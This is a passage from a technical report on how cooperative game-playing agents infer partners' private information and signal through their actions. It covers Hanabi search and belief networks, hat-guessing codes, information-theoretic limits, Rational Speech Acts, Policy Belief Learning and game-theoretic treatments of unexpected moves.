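Hu and colleagues compared the network's predictions with the exact belief and with a belief based only on grounded information. The network did considerably better than the grounded belief but worse than the exact one, especially late in the game. It is least reliable in positions that rarely came up in training, and search makes such positions more common because it looks for good moves that the blueprint overlooked. This may be why simulating to the end of the game gave a lower score than stopping after 16 moves.

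The network also learned to interpret only players who follow the blueprint. When both players independently used it to search, the average score fell from 24.48 to 24.34.

### Correcting a learned belief during play

A network trained on the blueprint gives the wrong belief once a player changes policy in the middle of a game. Training a network to take the new policy as an input is difficult because a policy assigns an action to every possible history, which is hard to encode.

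Sokota, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *A Fine-Tuning Approach to Belief State Modeling*, avoid this with belief fine-tuning. At each turn, the program draws hidden states from its belief about the previous turn and simulates what happens under the policy the player actually used. It then briefly retrains the belief network on the resulting pairs of hidden states and observations. The network doesn't need the policy as an input because the policy was already used to generate these training examples.

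The retraining also adapts the network to the current game, so it no longer has to be accurate for every position at once. Sokota and colleagues could therefore search from an approximate public belief in versions of Hanabi with too many states to list. But each new belief depends on samples from the old one, so errors can carry over. If the old belief gives the true hand almost no probability, the samples will probably omit that hand, and then retraining can't restore it.

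In one later comparison on the seven-card game, a single player using the search by Fickinger and colleagues averaged 24.14 points with an ordinary learned belief and 24.18 with fine-tuning. The difference is no larger than the sampling error, and fine-tuning raised the time per move from 35 to 100 seconds.

### Searching without a public belief

Sokota, Farina and colleagues (2023) make that comparison in *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning*, where they argue that planning from the public belief wastes effort in games with a lot of private information. Ann can see Ben's hand, but the public calculation also requires her to choose good moves for all the hands he doesn't have.

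Their alternative, mirror-descent search, considers only the situation that the player is actually in. The player draws hands from a learned belief and uses simulations to estimate the value $q(a)$ of each action, as in SPARTA. The new policy is then

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a) \propto \pi(a)\, e^{\eta q(a)}$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the blueprint's probability for the action and $\eta$ is the step size. The player takes the action with the highest new probability.

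Suppose the blueprint would discard with probability 90% and give a certain hint with probability 10%, and $\eta$ is 30. The hint beats the discard only if its estimated value is at least 0.073 points higher, because $e^{30 \times 0.073}$ is about 9. If the probabilities were 99% and 1%, the hint would have to be 0.153 points better. SPARTA requires the same 0.05-point advantage however unlikely the move is under the blueprint.

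The stricter requirement for unusual moves lets both players search without reconstructing each other's searches. Each still interprets the other's moves as if they came from the blueprint, which isn't quite true. But the moves that would most mislead a partner are those the blueprint would almost never make, and mirror-descent search makes them only for a large gain.

Sokota and colleagues proved that if all players update in this way everywhere, with exact values and a small enough step, the expected score can't fall. Their proof doesn't cover the program they tested, which estimates the values and always takes the most probable action. If the step is too large, the players move too far from the blueprint and can score less than they would without search.

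The table gives average scores, with the time per move in brackets. The standard errors are 0.02 to 0.03 for all the searches.

| Search | Players searching | Five cards each | Seven cards each |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARTA, learned belief | One | 24.52 (1 s) | 24.17 (1 s) |
| SPARTA, exact belief | Both | 24.61 (450 s) | Not feasible |
| Retraining the policy from the public belief | Both | 24.62 (180 s) | 24.18 (310 s) |
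| Mirror-descent search | Both | 24.62 (2 s) | 24.28 (2 s) |

Mirror-descent search matched the best methods in about a hundredth of the time with five cards, and scored higher with seven. The blueprints used with the public-belief methods and with mirror-descent search were equally strong without search, though not identical.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) had already applied the same kind of update to a network that imitated human Hanabi players. The search greatly improved the network's self-play score without making it worse at predicting human moves.

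### Results from 2025 and 2026

Ataraxos, the program behind the two-player average of 24.654 reported earlier, combines mirror-descent search with the card-by-card belief network. For each number of players, Sokota and colleagues trained the policy for two days and the belief network for one, on a single graphics processor. They then varied how many players searched:

| Team size | Nobody searches | One player searches | Everyone searches |
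|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.454 | 24.614 | 24.654 |
| 3 | 24.612 | 24.780 | 24.863 |
| 4 | 24.466 | 24.683 | 24.852 |
| 5 | 23.485 | 24.008 | 24.410 |

Each additional searcher raised the score, although the belief network had trained only on games without search. With five players, the share of perfect games rose from 27% to 58%.

The two-player score is about the same as the 24.66 that Hu and colleagues reported in 2021 for SPARTA with a larger blueprint, so the main advance with two players is the reduced computation. With four and five players, Lerer and colleagues had reached 24.96 and 24.94 by adding search to a hand-written program that uses hints as a numerical code and ignores their literal content. The Ataraxos scores are therefore records only for programs that learn their own policies.

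Sokota and colleagues also applied the method to *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two "peasants" cooperate against a "landlord". The belief network goes through the unseen cards from highest to lowest and predicts which player holds each one. Adding search for the peasants raised their average score from 0.71 to 0.83, while adding it for the landlord instead lowered the peasants' score from 0.71 to 0.61. With standard errors of about 0.035, these effects are too similar to tell apart, so they don't clearly support the researchers' suggestion that search is especially useful for coordination between the peasants.

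*Belief States For Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* uses learned beliefs to train the policy itself. A network first learns to estimate the hidden state and how uncertain that estimate is. The agents then learn their policies with these beliefs as input, so they don't have to learn to estimate the state and choose actions at the same time.

Sokota and colleagues measured the value of reading another player's choices most directly in Stratego, a board game in which two opponents hide the identities of their pieces. They replaced the learned belief with one that would be correct if the opponent moved at random, which leaves only grounded information. The program's Elo rating, where higher means a better expected result, was 2095 without search, 2148 with search and the random-player belief, and 2218 with search and the learned belief. The learned belief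 therefore accounted for more than half of the gain from search, although the uncertainty ranges of the two searching versions overlap slightly. The share could be larger in a cooperative game, where a partner has reason to make their choices informative.

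## Choosing actions that a partner can learn from

Ann can help Ben by choosing actions that would have been different if his cards had been different. How much he learns from one action depends on how closely her choices follow the private state. Information theory measures this as the mutual information between the private state $X$ and the action $U$:

$$I(X;U) = H(U) - H(U \mid X)$$

$H$ is entropy, the average uncertainty about something, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. $H(U)$ is Ben's uncertainty about Ann's action before she moves, and $H(U \mid X)$ is the uncertainty he would still have about her action if he knew the private state. The difference is how much her action reduces his uncertainty about that state, on average.

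In the earlier bridge example, a partner was equally likely to hold the queen alone or the queen and the jack. A partner who always plays the higher card plays the queen either way, so the card carries 0 bits about the holding. A partner who always plays the lower card reveals the holding, so the card carries 1 bit. If the partner picks at random, the card has an entropy of 0.81 bits, but 0.5 bits of that come from the random choice, so the card carries only 0.31 bits about the holding.

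With a deterministic policy, $H(U \mid X)$ is zero, so the information an action carries equals its entropy. Wittur (2018), in *Optimal Use of Communication Resources with Markovian Payoff Functions*, gives the general limit that a choice among $|A|$ options has an entropy of at most $\log_2 |A|$. For the 20 actions of two-player Hanabi, this limit is about 4.3 bits, while identifying one of nine million equally likely hands would take about 23 bits.

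Ann will usually convey less than 4.3 bits, because her action also has to be a good move. Ten of the 20 actions play or discard one of her own cards. If she chose among these to tell Ben about his hand, she would often lose a life or a useful card. The ten hints alone could carry at most 3.3 bits, and only those that match a card in Ben's hand are legal.

### Hat-guessing codes

With more than two players, one action can inform several partners at once. *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display* (2015) shows how to do this in five-player Hanabi using a code from a hat puzzle. In the puzzle, five players each wear a red or blue hat and see every hat but their own. They take turns guessing their own color aloud. The first player says "blue" if the number of blue hats on the other four is odd, and "red" if it is even. That guess is right only half the time, but everyone else can then work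 out their own color. For example, if the first player says "blue" and the second sees one blue hat on the other three listeners, the second player's own hat must be red. On average, 4.5 guesses are correct, compared with 2.5 if everyone guesses at random.

In Hanabi, each player's hand takes the place of the hat, and a number from 0 to 7 takes the place of the color. In the simpler of two strategies, the numbers 0 to 3 tell a player to play the first, second, third or fourth card, and 4 to 7 tell the player to discard one of them (in a five-player game, each player holds four cards). The player giving the hint adds up the numbers for the other four hands and takes the remainder after dividing by 8:

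$$g = c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4 \pmod 8$$

The player can convey $g$ in eight ways, by choosing one of four partners and naming either a rank or a color. All eight are always available, since every card has both. Suppose the four numbers are 0, 4, 0 and 2, so that $g$ is 6. The code for 6 is a color hint to the third player on the left. The partner whose number is 2 sees the hands with 0, 4 and 0, subtracts their sum from 6 to get 2, and knows to play the third card.

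The hint is one of eight messages, so it carries at most 3 bits, but each of the four partners learns 3 bits about their own hand because each combines it with the visible hands of the other three. Someone who saw none of the hands would learn only the sum.

In the more advanced strategy, the number narrows down the identity of the card in each hand that is most likely to be playable. Suppose this card has 16 possible identities, and three of them are 1s that the team no longer needs. The players put these three in one group, give six other identities a group each, and put the last seven in the eighth group. At most two hints are then enough to identify the card, unless it is one of the unneeded 1s. The players choose the card and the groups using only public information, so everyone can work out everyone else's number.

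The two strategies and a team that looked at its own cards each played a million simulated games:

| Five-player strategy | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|
| Hints recommend a move | 23.00 | 16% |
| Hints narrow down a card | 24.68 | 76% |
| Players look at their own cards | 24.87 | 91% |

The cheating players followed a simple routine, so their score isn't an upper limit. *Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* (2018) reports that a program by Jeff Wu used a code of this kind to get a perfect score in about 90% of four-player games.

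The code becomes much less useful as the team gets smaller. With $n$ players, the choice of a partner and of rank or color gives $2(n-1)$ messages:

| Players | Messages | Most bits each partner can learn | Partners who learn from the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 2.6 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Two players could also use the particular color or rank as part of the code, but Ann can name only the colors and ranks in Ben's hand. Hu and Foerster attribute the poor two-player results of such codes to having fewer actions to choose from. A two-player team also has no third player whose hand could let one hint convey several messages.

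### Trading good play against information

In some games, a player can inform a partner only by making a worse move. Gossner, Hernandez and Neyman (2006), in *Optimal Use of Communication Resources*, studied how much a team can gain from such moves. In a simple version, which they introduced in *Online Matching Pennies* (2003), a fair coin gives a 0 or a 1 in each round. One player, the forecaster, knows the whole sequence in advance, while the other, the agent, sees only past rounds. In each round, both choose 0 or 1 at the same time, and the team earns a point if both match the coin. They can agree on a code before the game, but once it starts they can communicate only through their choices.

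If the forecaster and the agent don't communicate, the agent is right half the time and they average half a point per round. *Endogenous vs. Exogenous Transmission of Information* (García-Gallego, Hernández-Rojas and Rodrigo-González, 2013) describes a simple improvement. In odd rounds the forecaster plays the number that will come up in the next round, and in even rounds the agent copies it. They always score in even rounds and score a quarter of the time in odd ones, for an average of 5/8.

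They can do better with blocks of three rounds, in which the agent always plays the block's more common number. If one round has the other number, the agent gets it wrong and the pair loses the point whatever the forecaster plays, so the forecaster can use that round to signal the more common number of the next block. If all three numbers are the same, the forecaster signals in the third round, and the pair loses that point half the time. This averages 17/24, or about 0.71, points per round.

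Gossner and colleagues found the limit for all such codes. Let $X$ be the coin's number, $A$ the forecaster's choice and $B$ the agent's. In the form that Cuff and Zhao (2011), in *Coordination using Implicit Communication*, give for this game, the limit is

$$I(X;B) \le H(A \mid X, B)$$

The left side is the information about the coin that the agent's choices reflect. The right side is how much the forecaster's choice still varies once the coin and the agent's choice are known, which is how much information a message can carry. As Wittur explains, Gossner and colleagues proved that every pair of strategies satisfies this kind of constraint over a long game, and that players can achieve any pattern of play that satisfies it.

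The best average score $x$ in the coin game therefore solves

$$H(x) + (1-x)\log_2 3 = 1$$

where $H(x)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $x$. The $\log_2 3$ appears because the best code uses the three ways of failing equally often: only the forecaster is wrong, only the agent is wrong, or both are. The solution is about 0.81, although Cuff and Zhao give it as 0.82. The agent is right in 87% of rounds, and the forecaster deliberately chooses the wrong number in about 13%. Half of those errors come in rounds that the agent was going to get wrong anyway, so they cost nothing.

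Cuff and Zhao showed that the limit stays the same even if the agent never sees the coin and learns only from the forecaster's choices. Their result also covers other payoffs, as long as the game repeats many times and the forecaster knows the whole sequence. The formula doesn't give Ann a target in Hanabi, because the game is short and she can't see the cards still in the deck, but it does show why a team trying to maximize its score may accept some bad moves.

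García-Gallego and colleagues had 180 students play games of 55 rounds in pairs. Pairs that could not talk averaged 26.2 points, and pairs that could chat for three minutes before each game averaged 31.9. The limit of 0.81 points per round would give about 45. The researchers conclude that some of the silent pairs also communicated through their choices. Their best evidence is that pairs scored highest when the informed player made an error and the partner seemed to respond to it. But only five pairs in each game did this, and the errors may have been accidents. The silent pairs also averaged less than the 27.5 points that a pair can expect without communicating. Even with chat, only two of the 30 pairs in one session agreed to use deliberate errors as signals.

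### Rational Speech Acts

If Ann and Ben have no code, the regress of each predicting the other's reasoning returns. The Rational Speech Acts framework, a model of how people interpret language, avoids it by starting with a listener who takes words literally. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set out its three layers, which in this report's notation are

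$$P_{L_0}(x \mid u) \propto P(x)\,\mathbf{1}[u \text{ is true of } x]$$

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log P_{L_0}(x \mid u) - C(u)]\big)$$

$$P_{L_1}(x \mid u) \propto P(x)\,P_{S_1}(u \mid x)$$

The literal listener $L_0$ rules out every state in which the words $u$ would be false. The speaker $S_1$ prefers words that make the literal listener more confident of the true state $x$, after subtracting a penalty $C(u)$ for using those words. The pragmatic listener $L_1$ applies Bayes' rule to the speaker's choice. The number $\alpha$ has the same role as $\beta$ in the softmax model.

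Suppose a speaker wants to point out one of three objects, a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and can say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". All words cost the same, all objects are equally likely and $\alpha$ is 1. The speaker says "blue":

| | Blue square | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's probability after "blue" | 50% | 50% |
| Speaker's chance of saying "blue" for this object | 50% | 33% |
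| Pragmatic listener's probability after "blue" | 60% | 40% |

If the speaker means the blue circle, "circle" would make the literal listener certain of it and "blue" would make the listener only 50% sure, so the speaker is twice as likely to say "circle" as "blue". If the speaker means the blue square, "blue" and "square" are equally informative, so the speaker is equally likely to say either. The pragmatic listener therefore treats "blue" as stronger evidence for the blue square than for the blue circle. *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (2022) describes this step as counterfactual reasoning about why the speaker didn't choose an alternative.

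If $\alpha$ is 4, the speaker picks the most informative word more reliably, and the probability of the square rises to 89%. The prior matters too. If the listener had expected the speaker to mean the blue circle 70% of the time and the blue square 30%, hearing "blue" with $\alpha$ at 1 would lower the probability of the circle only to 61%, so the circle would still be the better guess.

In Hanabi, the literal listener would be a player who uses only grounded information. Ann could then value each hint by what such a player would learn from it, which gives Ben the $Q$ he needed to model her choices. But this recursion can't produce every useful signal. *(RSA)^2* (2025) points out that the pragmatic listener assigns zero probability to any meaning the literal listener rules out, so the basic model can't account for irony. The recursion also can't produce an arbitrary code. If a literal listener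 would learn equally little from "red" and "white" about whether Ben's newest card is playable, Ann has no reason to prefer either hint when the card is playable, so Ben can't learn from her choice whether it is.

### A person who teaches a robot the goal

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan proposed in 2016, the private information is the goal. A person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it, and the robot must infer it from the person's actions. Tian, Zou and colleagues note in *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions* (2020) that the best solutions require behavior that conveys information. The person may therefore choose an action that would be poor for someone working alone.

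For example, suppose the two are laying a table for either breakfast or dinner, which are equally likely, and the person moves first. Putting out a cup earns 1 point for either meal. Putting out a wine glass earns 0.8 points for dinner and nothing for breakfast. The robot then earns another point for the team if it prepares the right meal.

If the person considers only the immediate reward, they always put out a cup. The robot learns nothing and is right half the time, so the average total is 1.5. If the person instead puts out a wine glass for dinner and a cup for breakfast, the robot always knows the meal, and the average is 1.9. Giving up 0.2 points at dinner raises the robot's chance of success for both meals, because the cup now indicates breakfast. The gain depends on the robot correctly assuming that the person is teaching.

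### Policy Belief Learning

Tian and colleagues developed a method that trains players to inform each other in this way. Policy Belief Learning uses one neural network to estimate the partner's private state and another to choose actions:

1. The program first trains a policy that ignores the partner.
2. Copies of the current policy play each other. From these games, the belief network learns to predict a player's private state from that player's actions and the public information.
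3. The program holds the belief network fixed and trains the policy on the game's reward plus a bonus for informing the partner.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, so that the belief network learns the new signals and the policy can build on them.

The bonus compares the partner's belief after an action with the best belief the partner has had so far. When the belief is a distribution over a list of possible states, the bonus is

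$$r_c = \log b_{t+1}(x) - \log b^*(x)$$

Here $b_{t+1}(x)$ is the probability the partner assigns to the true private state $x$ after the action, and $b^*(x)$ is the highest probability they assigned it before. An action that raises the probability from 25% to a new high of 50% earns a bonus of $\log 2$. Because the bonus is measured from the previous high, a player can't collect it again by misleading the partner and then correcting the mistake. The speaker in the Rational Speech Acts model also tries to raise the log probability of the true state, but that model begins with a literal listener, while here the listener learns from the policy's own games.

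The total reward is $r_e + w r_c$, where $r_e$ is the reward from the game, $r_c$ is the bonus, and $w$ is the bonus's weight. In bridge, Tian and colleagues started $w$ at 5 and gradually reduced it. The program computes the bonus from one player's private state and the other's belief, both of which it has during training. The players don't need the bonus once they have learned the policy.

Tian and colleagues first tried the method on the two-card matrix game that Foerster and colleagues had used for BAD. The players learned to use two of the first player's actions to identify the card. They scored close to the maximum, about the same as BAD and well above ordinary policy training.

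They then tried bridge bidding without competition, in which two partners bid and their opponents always pass. A bid names a suit (or no trumps) and a number of tricks, and the last bid becomes the contract the pair has to fulfill. Each bid has to be higher than the one before, so a bid that describes a hand also limits which contracts the pair can still choose. To estimate a contract's score, the researchers dealt the opponents' cards at random 20 times and calculated the result of perfect play with all cards visible.

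They removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Change to the method | Effect on bidding |
|---|---|
| No belief about the partner | Learned faster at first, but soon stopped improving; the full method passed it after about 400 training iterations |
| No bonus | Better than having no belief, but slower than the full method later in training |
| Belief network trained only once | Worse than the full method |
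| Only the most recent bid remembered | Worse than remembering all bids |

The comparison with the version without the bonus is the most useful, because that version used the same networks and training schedule. It shows that players can learn some signals from the game's reward alone, but the bonus helps them learn more. The first three comparisons used six training runs each and tested the players on 30,000 deals.

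Tian and colleagues' method did not clearly beat the best earlier result in bridge. An earlier program, Penetrative Q-Learning, relied on a fixed maximum number of bids and a separate rule for choosing the final contract, and did much worse without the contract rule. Tian and colleagues suggest that their method could reach the best scores with similar rules, but they left such rules out to test a general approach.

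The learned bids are easy to interpret using high-card points, which count 4 for an ace, 3 for a king, 2 for a queen and 1 for a jack. The average hand has 10. The table compares the opening player's hand with the partner's belief about it:

| Opening bid | Actual points, on average | Points the partner expects |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| One spade | 11.2, of which 4.5 in spades | 11.1, of which 4.6 in spades |
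| Three no trumps | 18.3 | 18.5 |

A bid of one in a suit shows strength in that suit, and a pass shows a weak hand. The partner's expectations are accurate on average, but the partner may not be able to identify the cards in a particular hand.

Tian and colleagues also tested the bonus with players who did not share a belief network. A guide could see which of three landmarks a listener had to reach, but could communicate only by moving. Since the guide couldn't see the listener's belief, it used its own belief network to estimate how informative its movements were. With the bonus, the guide went to the right landmark and the listener learned to follow. Without it, the listener ignored the guide and went to the middle of the three landmarks. Signaling was easy here because the reward depended only on the listener's distance from the goal, so the guide could go anywhere without reducing the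 reward.

Fuchs and colleagues adapted the bonus to Hanabi. Ann can see Ben's hand, so she can calculate how much closer a hint brings his estimated belief to the truth without using information the rules hide from her. Giving the agents an estimate of their partner's belief did not by itself improve on the standard learning program, but adding the bonus did, by about two points with five players. The estimate of Ben's belief uses only hints and card counts, so the bonus rewards a hint's literal content but not anything more it signals by convention.

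### How random exploration blurs a signal

The random actions that a program tries in training make players harder to interpret, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. In a common method, $\epsilon$-greedy exploration, a player takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise takes the greedy action, the one that currently looks best. Let $u^*(x)$ be the greedy action in state $x$ and $|U|$ the number of actions. The likelihood of an action $u$ is then

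$$P(u \mid x) = (1-\epsilon)\,\mathbf{1}[u^*(x) = u] + \frac{\epsilon}{|U|}$$

Because of the second term, Ann's choice no longer rules out any state. If $m$ is the prior probability of the states in which $u$ is the greedy action, their probability after he sees $u$ is

$$\frac{m\,(1-\epsilon+\epsilon/|U|)}{m\,(1-\epsilon)+\epsilon/|U|}$$

With 20 actions, this gives:

| Exploration rate $\epsilon$ | If the greedy action fits 5% of states | If it fits 1% of states |
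|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 90.5% | 64.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 17.5% |

The rarer signal should give Ben more information, but exploration reduces its reliability more, because random actions account for a larger share of the times he sees it. If Ben learns during training that the signal is unreliable, he will respond to it less, and Ann will have less reason to use it. At an exploration rate of 1, he learns nothing from her actions beyond their grounded information.

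BAD avoids the problem by exploring with deterministic partial policies that every player knows. Hu and Foerster found a simpler solution, the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD). On each turn in training, the active player chooses both a greedy action and an exploratory one. The player takes the exploratory action, which the partners see, but their networks also receive the greedy action as an input. If Ann wanted to name red but discarded at random, Ben sees the discard and also learns that she would have named red. The update on the greedy action is therefore the deterministic filter again, without $\epsilon$. SAD doesn't calculate the resulting belief explicitly. Instead, its networks have a memory and learn to use the greedy actions. After training, the players stop exploring, so the action Ben sees is the greedy action. The program uses it for both inputs, so the players don't need to exchange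 extra information during a real game.

In the matrix game, where the maximum is 10, adding the greedy action raised the average of ordinary Q-learning from about 9.5 to 9.97 over 100 training runs. In Hanabi, Hu and Foerster trained each version 13 times for each team size. These are the average scores under the published rules:

| Players | Each player learns separately | Players learn a joint value | Joint value and greedy action (SAD) |
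|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.77 | 23.83 | 23.87 |
| 3 | 23.02 | 23.71 | 23.69 |
| 4 | 21.99 | 23.03 | 23.27 |
| 5 | 20.60 | 21.18 | 22.06 |

The extra input made a clear difference only with five players. With two, the gain of 0.04 points was about the size of the standard error, although the share of perfect games rose from 45.0% to 47.9%. One possible reason is that exploration hid little of the information in players' actions, because the highest exploration rate in these runs was 10% and most games used a much lower one.

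The best SAD runs nevertheless set records for learning programs in 2019. With five players, the best run averaged 23.01, compared with 16.80 for the previous best learning program. Much of that improvement came from the rest of the training method, since the best run without the greedy action reached 21.80. Hu and Foerster also trained the network to predict hidden facts about the game. This raised the best two-player score from 24.01 to 24.08, then the highest by any method, but lowered the scores of larger teams.

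Later learning programs have beaten all these scores. SAD's conventions were of little use to partners from other training runs. Hu and Foerster suggest that SAD scored lower than the hat-guessing codes because it doesn't deliberately explore different conventions.

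## Interpreting an action the partner was not expected to take

Suppose Ben works out what Ann would have done for each hand he could be holding, and none would have led to the move she made. Her move has zero likelihood under every hand, so the deterministic filter deletes them all, and Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. Ben is left with no belief about his hand, but he still has to move.

Economists run into the same problem when they study equilibria. *Inertial Updating* (2023) explains that players' beliefs come from the equilibrium strategies, so any action outside those strategies has probability zero, and Bayes' rule doesn't define how to update beliefs after it.

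The filter can also eliminate every possible hand over two moves. Say Ben gives a card a 30% chance of being playable. Ann makes a move that the blueprint allows only if the card is playable, so the filter deletes every hand in which it isn't. A turn later, with the stacks unchanged, she makes a move that the blueprint allows only if the card is not playable, which deletes the rest. At least one of her moves departed from the blueprint, but Ben can't tell from the filter which.

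Ben can treat the odd move as a mistake, or he can assume that Ann meant it and ask what would make it a good move.

### Treating the action as a mistake

The simplest repair is to give every action a small probability in every state. In the two-move example, let $e_1$ be the chance that Ann makes the first move although the card is not playable, and $e_2$ the chance that she makes the second move although it is. If she is almost certain to make each move in the case it belongs to, the odds that the card is playable are

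$$\frac{0.3}{0.7} \times \frac{e_2}{e_1}$$

| $e_1$ | $e_2$ | Chance that the card is playable |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 30% |
| 1% | 5% | 68% |
| 5% | 1% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 68% |

Ben's conclusion depends entirely on which mistake he thinks is more likely. This is true even if he assumes that Ann hardly ever makes mistakes, because dividing both error rates by 100 doesn't change their ratio.

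Game theorists face the same difficulty in defining sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982. It requires the belief after an unexpected action to be the limit of beliefs in which every action has some small probability. Roger Myerson later gave an equivalent condition, in which an observer has a belief to adopt after every event, even one with probability zero. Roughly, the observer keeps an ordered list of beliefs and moves to the next one when the current belief rules out what has happened.

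Neither version specifies which mistakes are more likely. In an example from *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (2026), everyone is supposed to choose R, but the fifth player learns that only two of the four earlier players did. If two particular players are much more prone to mistakes than the others, the fifth player can be almost certain that those two deviated. The same is true of any other pair, and averages of these beliefs cover every possible belief about which two deviated.

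BAD also leaves some probability on cards that the partner's choices seem to rule out. Foerster and colleagues gave a weight of 0.01 to the belief based only on hints and card counts, and 0.99 to the belief that also uses the partner's choices. A card that is 20% likely from hints and counts alone therefore keeps a probability of at least 0.2%. A weight of 0.1 on the first belief also worked. BAD's players never depart from their shared partial policy, so the safeguard mainly protects them from the program's own errors, such as wrongly ruling out a card that few of the sampled hands contain.

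Human partners do make unexpected moves. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) note in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* that SPARTA's exact belief may rule out every possible hand if the partner departs even slightly from the blueprint. They instead use a belief network trained on games in which the players sometimes explore. This network tends to give sensible beliefs even after a move that the model of the partner didn't predict.

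An unexpected move may also lead to a position that the network choosing Ben's actions was not trained on, where its choice could be arbitrarily bad. Hu and colleagues therefore add search during play, since simulating a few moves ahead is often enough to show that an action would be disastrous.

### Forward induction and the intuitive criterion

If Ann chose the unexpected move on purpose, she must have expected to gain something from it. Inferring what a player must know or expect from an unexpected action is called forward induction. It relies on the principle that a rational player never picks a strategy if another one is better whatever the others do, because no belief about the others could justify that choice (*Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

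Suppose an employer can't tell trained applicants from untrained ones. A trained worker is worth 5 to the employer and an untrained one 1, and 90% of applicants are trained. Applicants can take an optional course that teaches nothing useful and would cost a trained applicant 0.2 and an untrained one 1. Nobody takes it, so the employer pays everyone the average value, 4.6. Then an applicant arrives who has taken the course.

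Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the employer should believe about an applicant who takes the course, because the employer expected nobody to take it. But the employer will never pay more than 5, so an untrained applicant who takes the course could end up with at most $5 - 1 = 4$, which is less than the 4.6 available without it. A trained applicant who takes the course could end up with 4.8. So if the applicant took the course to gain by it, the applicant must be trained.

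In 1987, In-Koo Cho and David Kreps turned this reasoning into a test for equilibria called the intuitive criterion. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) describes it in two steps. Let $V^*(x)$ be what a player in private state $x$ gets in the equilibrium, and let $V(x,u,r)$ be what that player gets from the unexpected action $u$ if the observer responds with $r$.

1. Find the states in which the player could benefit from $u$. These form the set
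$$D = \{x : V^*(x) \le \max_{r \in R} V(x,u,r)\}$$
where $R$ contains every response that would be best for the observer under some belief.
2. Suppose the observer believes that only players in $D$ would choose $u$. Let $R_D$ contain the responses that would be best under some such belief. The equilibrium fails the test if, for some $x$ in $D$,
$$\min_{r \in R_D} V(x,u,r) > V^*(x)$$

In the example, $D$ contains only trained applicants. An employer who knows this pays them 5, which leaves them with 4.8 instead of 4.6, so the equilibrium without the course fails.

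Cho and Kreps stated the criterion for finitely many private states. *Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (2026) extends it to infinitely many. With infinitely many states, Bayes' rule can also fail to determine a belief because only a negligible set of players would take the action.

The main objection to forward induction is that the unexpected action is evidence against the observer's model. The employer was sure that no applicant would take the course, but one did, so the employer now has less reason to assume that applicants are rational and know what the employer pays. This applicant may have misread the advertisement, for example.

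Another problem with the intuitive criterion is that it compares the unexpected action with a payoff that may not last. If all trained applicants start taking the course, the employer will conclude that anyone without it is untrained and pay them 1. An untrained applicant would then rather take the course and get 4. Once everyone takes it, the employer can pay only 4.6 again, and every applicant is worse off than before by the cost of the course.

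This second problem matters less when the players share a reward, because Ann gains nothing by misleading Ben into a worse move. A new signal may also change what Ben can infer when Ann doesn't use it, but he can always respond as he did before, so the team need not lose anything.

### Self-explaining deviations

Hu, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination*, applied this kind of reasoning to cooperative games. They begin with a real emergency call in Oregon. The caller asked for a pizza and insisted even after the dispatcher said it was the wrong number. Because the request made no sense as an ordinary emergency call, the dispatcher realized that the caller couldn't speak freely. The dispatcher asked whether "the other guy" was still there and told the police to arrive with their sirens off.

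Hu and colleagues call such an action a self-explaining deviation. Let $B$ be the public belief, $x$ Ann's private state and $\pi$ the blueprint. Let $q_\pi(B,x)$ be the score Ann expects if everyone follows the blueprint, and $q_\pi(B,x,u_1,u_2)$ the score she expects if she takes $u_1$, Ben responds with $u_2$ and everyone then returns to the blueprint. The pair $(u_1,u_2)$ is a self-explaining deviation if it meets three conditions:

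- $q_\pi(B,x,u_1,u_2) \ge q_\pi(B,x)$, so Ann expects the team to do at least as well as under the blueprint.
- $P(u_1 \mid \pi, B) \le \epsilon$, so Ann's action is very unlikely under the blueprint and Ben can recognize it as a deviation.
- $u_2 \sim f(B,u_1)$, so Ben's response depends only on the public belief and Ann's action, and Ann can work it out in advance.

The definition assumes that both players know the blueprint and each knows that the other knows it. Hu and colleagues also assume that players take turns, that everyone sees each action, and that Ben doesn't need his own private information to find the right response.

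### The trampoline-tiger game

Hu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small game. Ann is on a balcony and Ben is on the ground next to a lever. The lever releases either a trampoline, which would let Ann land safely, or a tiger, which would eat Ben. Ann can see which it is, but Ben can't. Ann decides whether to jump, then Ben sees her choice and decides whether to pull the lever.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a trampoline, a safe landing is worth 1 point, and each death costs 10:

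| Ann | Ben | Score with a trampoline | Score with a tiger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | Leaves the lever | 0 | 0 |
| Stays | Pulls it | 0 | −10 |
| Jumps | Leaves the lever | −10 | −10 |
| Jumps | Pulls it | 1 | −20 |

Under the blueprint, Ann stays, Ben doesn't pull the lever, and they score 0. If only Ann changes her move and jumps, she dies. If only Ben changes his and pulls the lever, the average score is $0.9 \times (-10) = -9$. Neither can improve the score alone, so the blueprint is an equilibrium. A search method such as SPARTA, which changes one player's move and assumes that the others follow the blueprint, therefore can't find a better strategy than the blueprint here.

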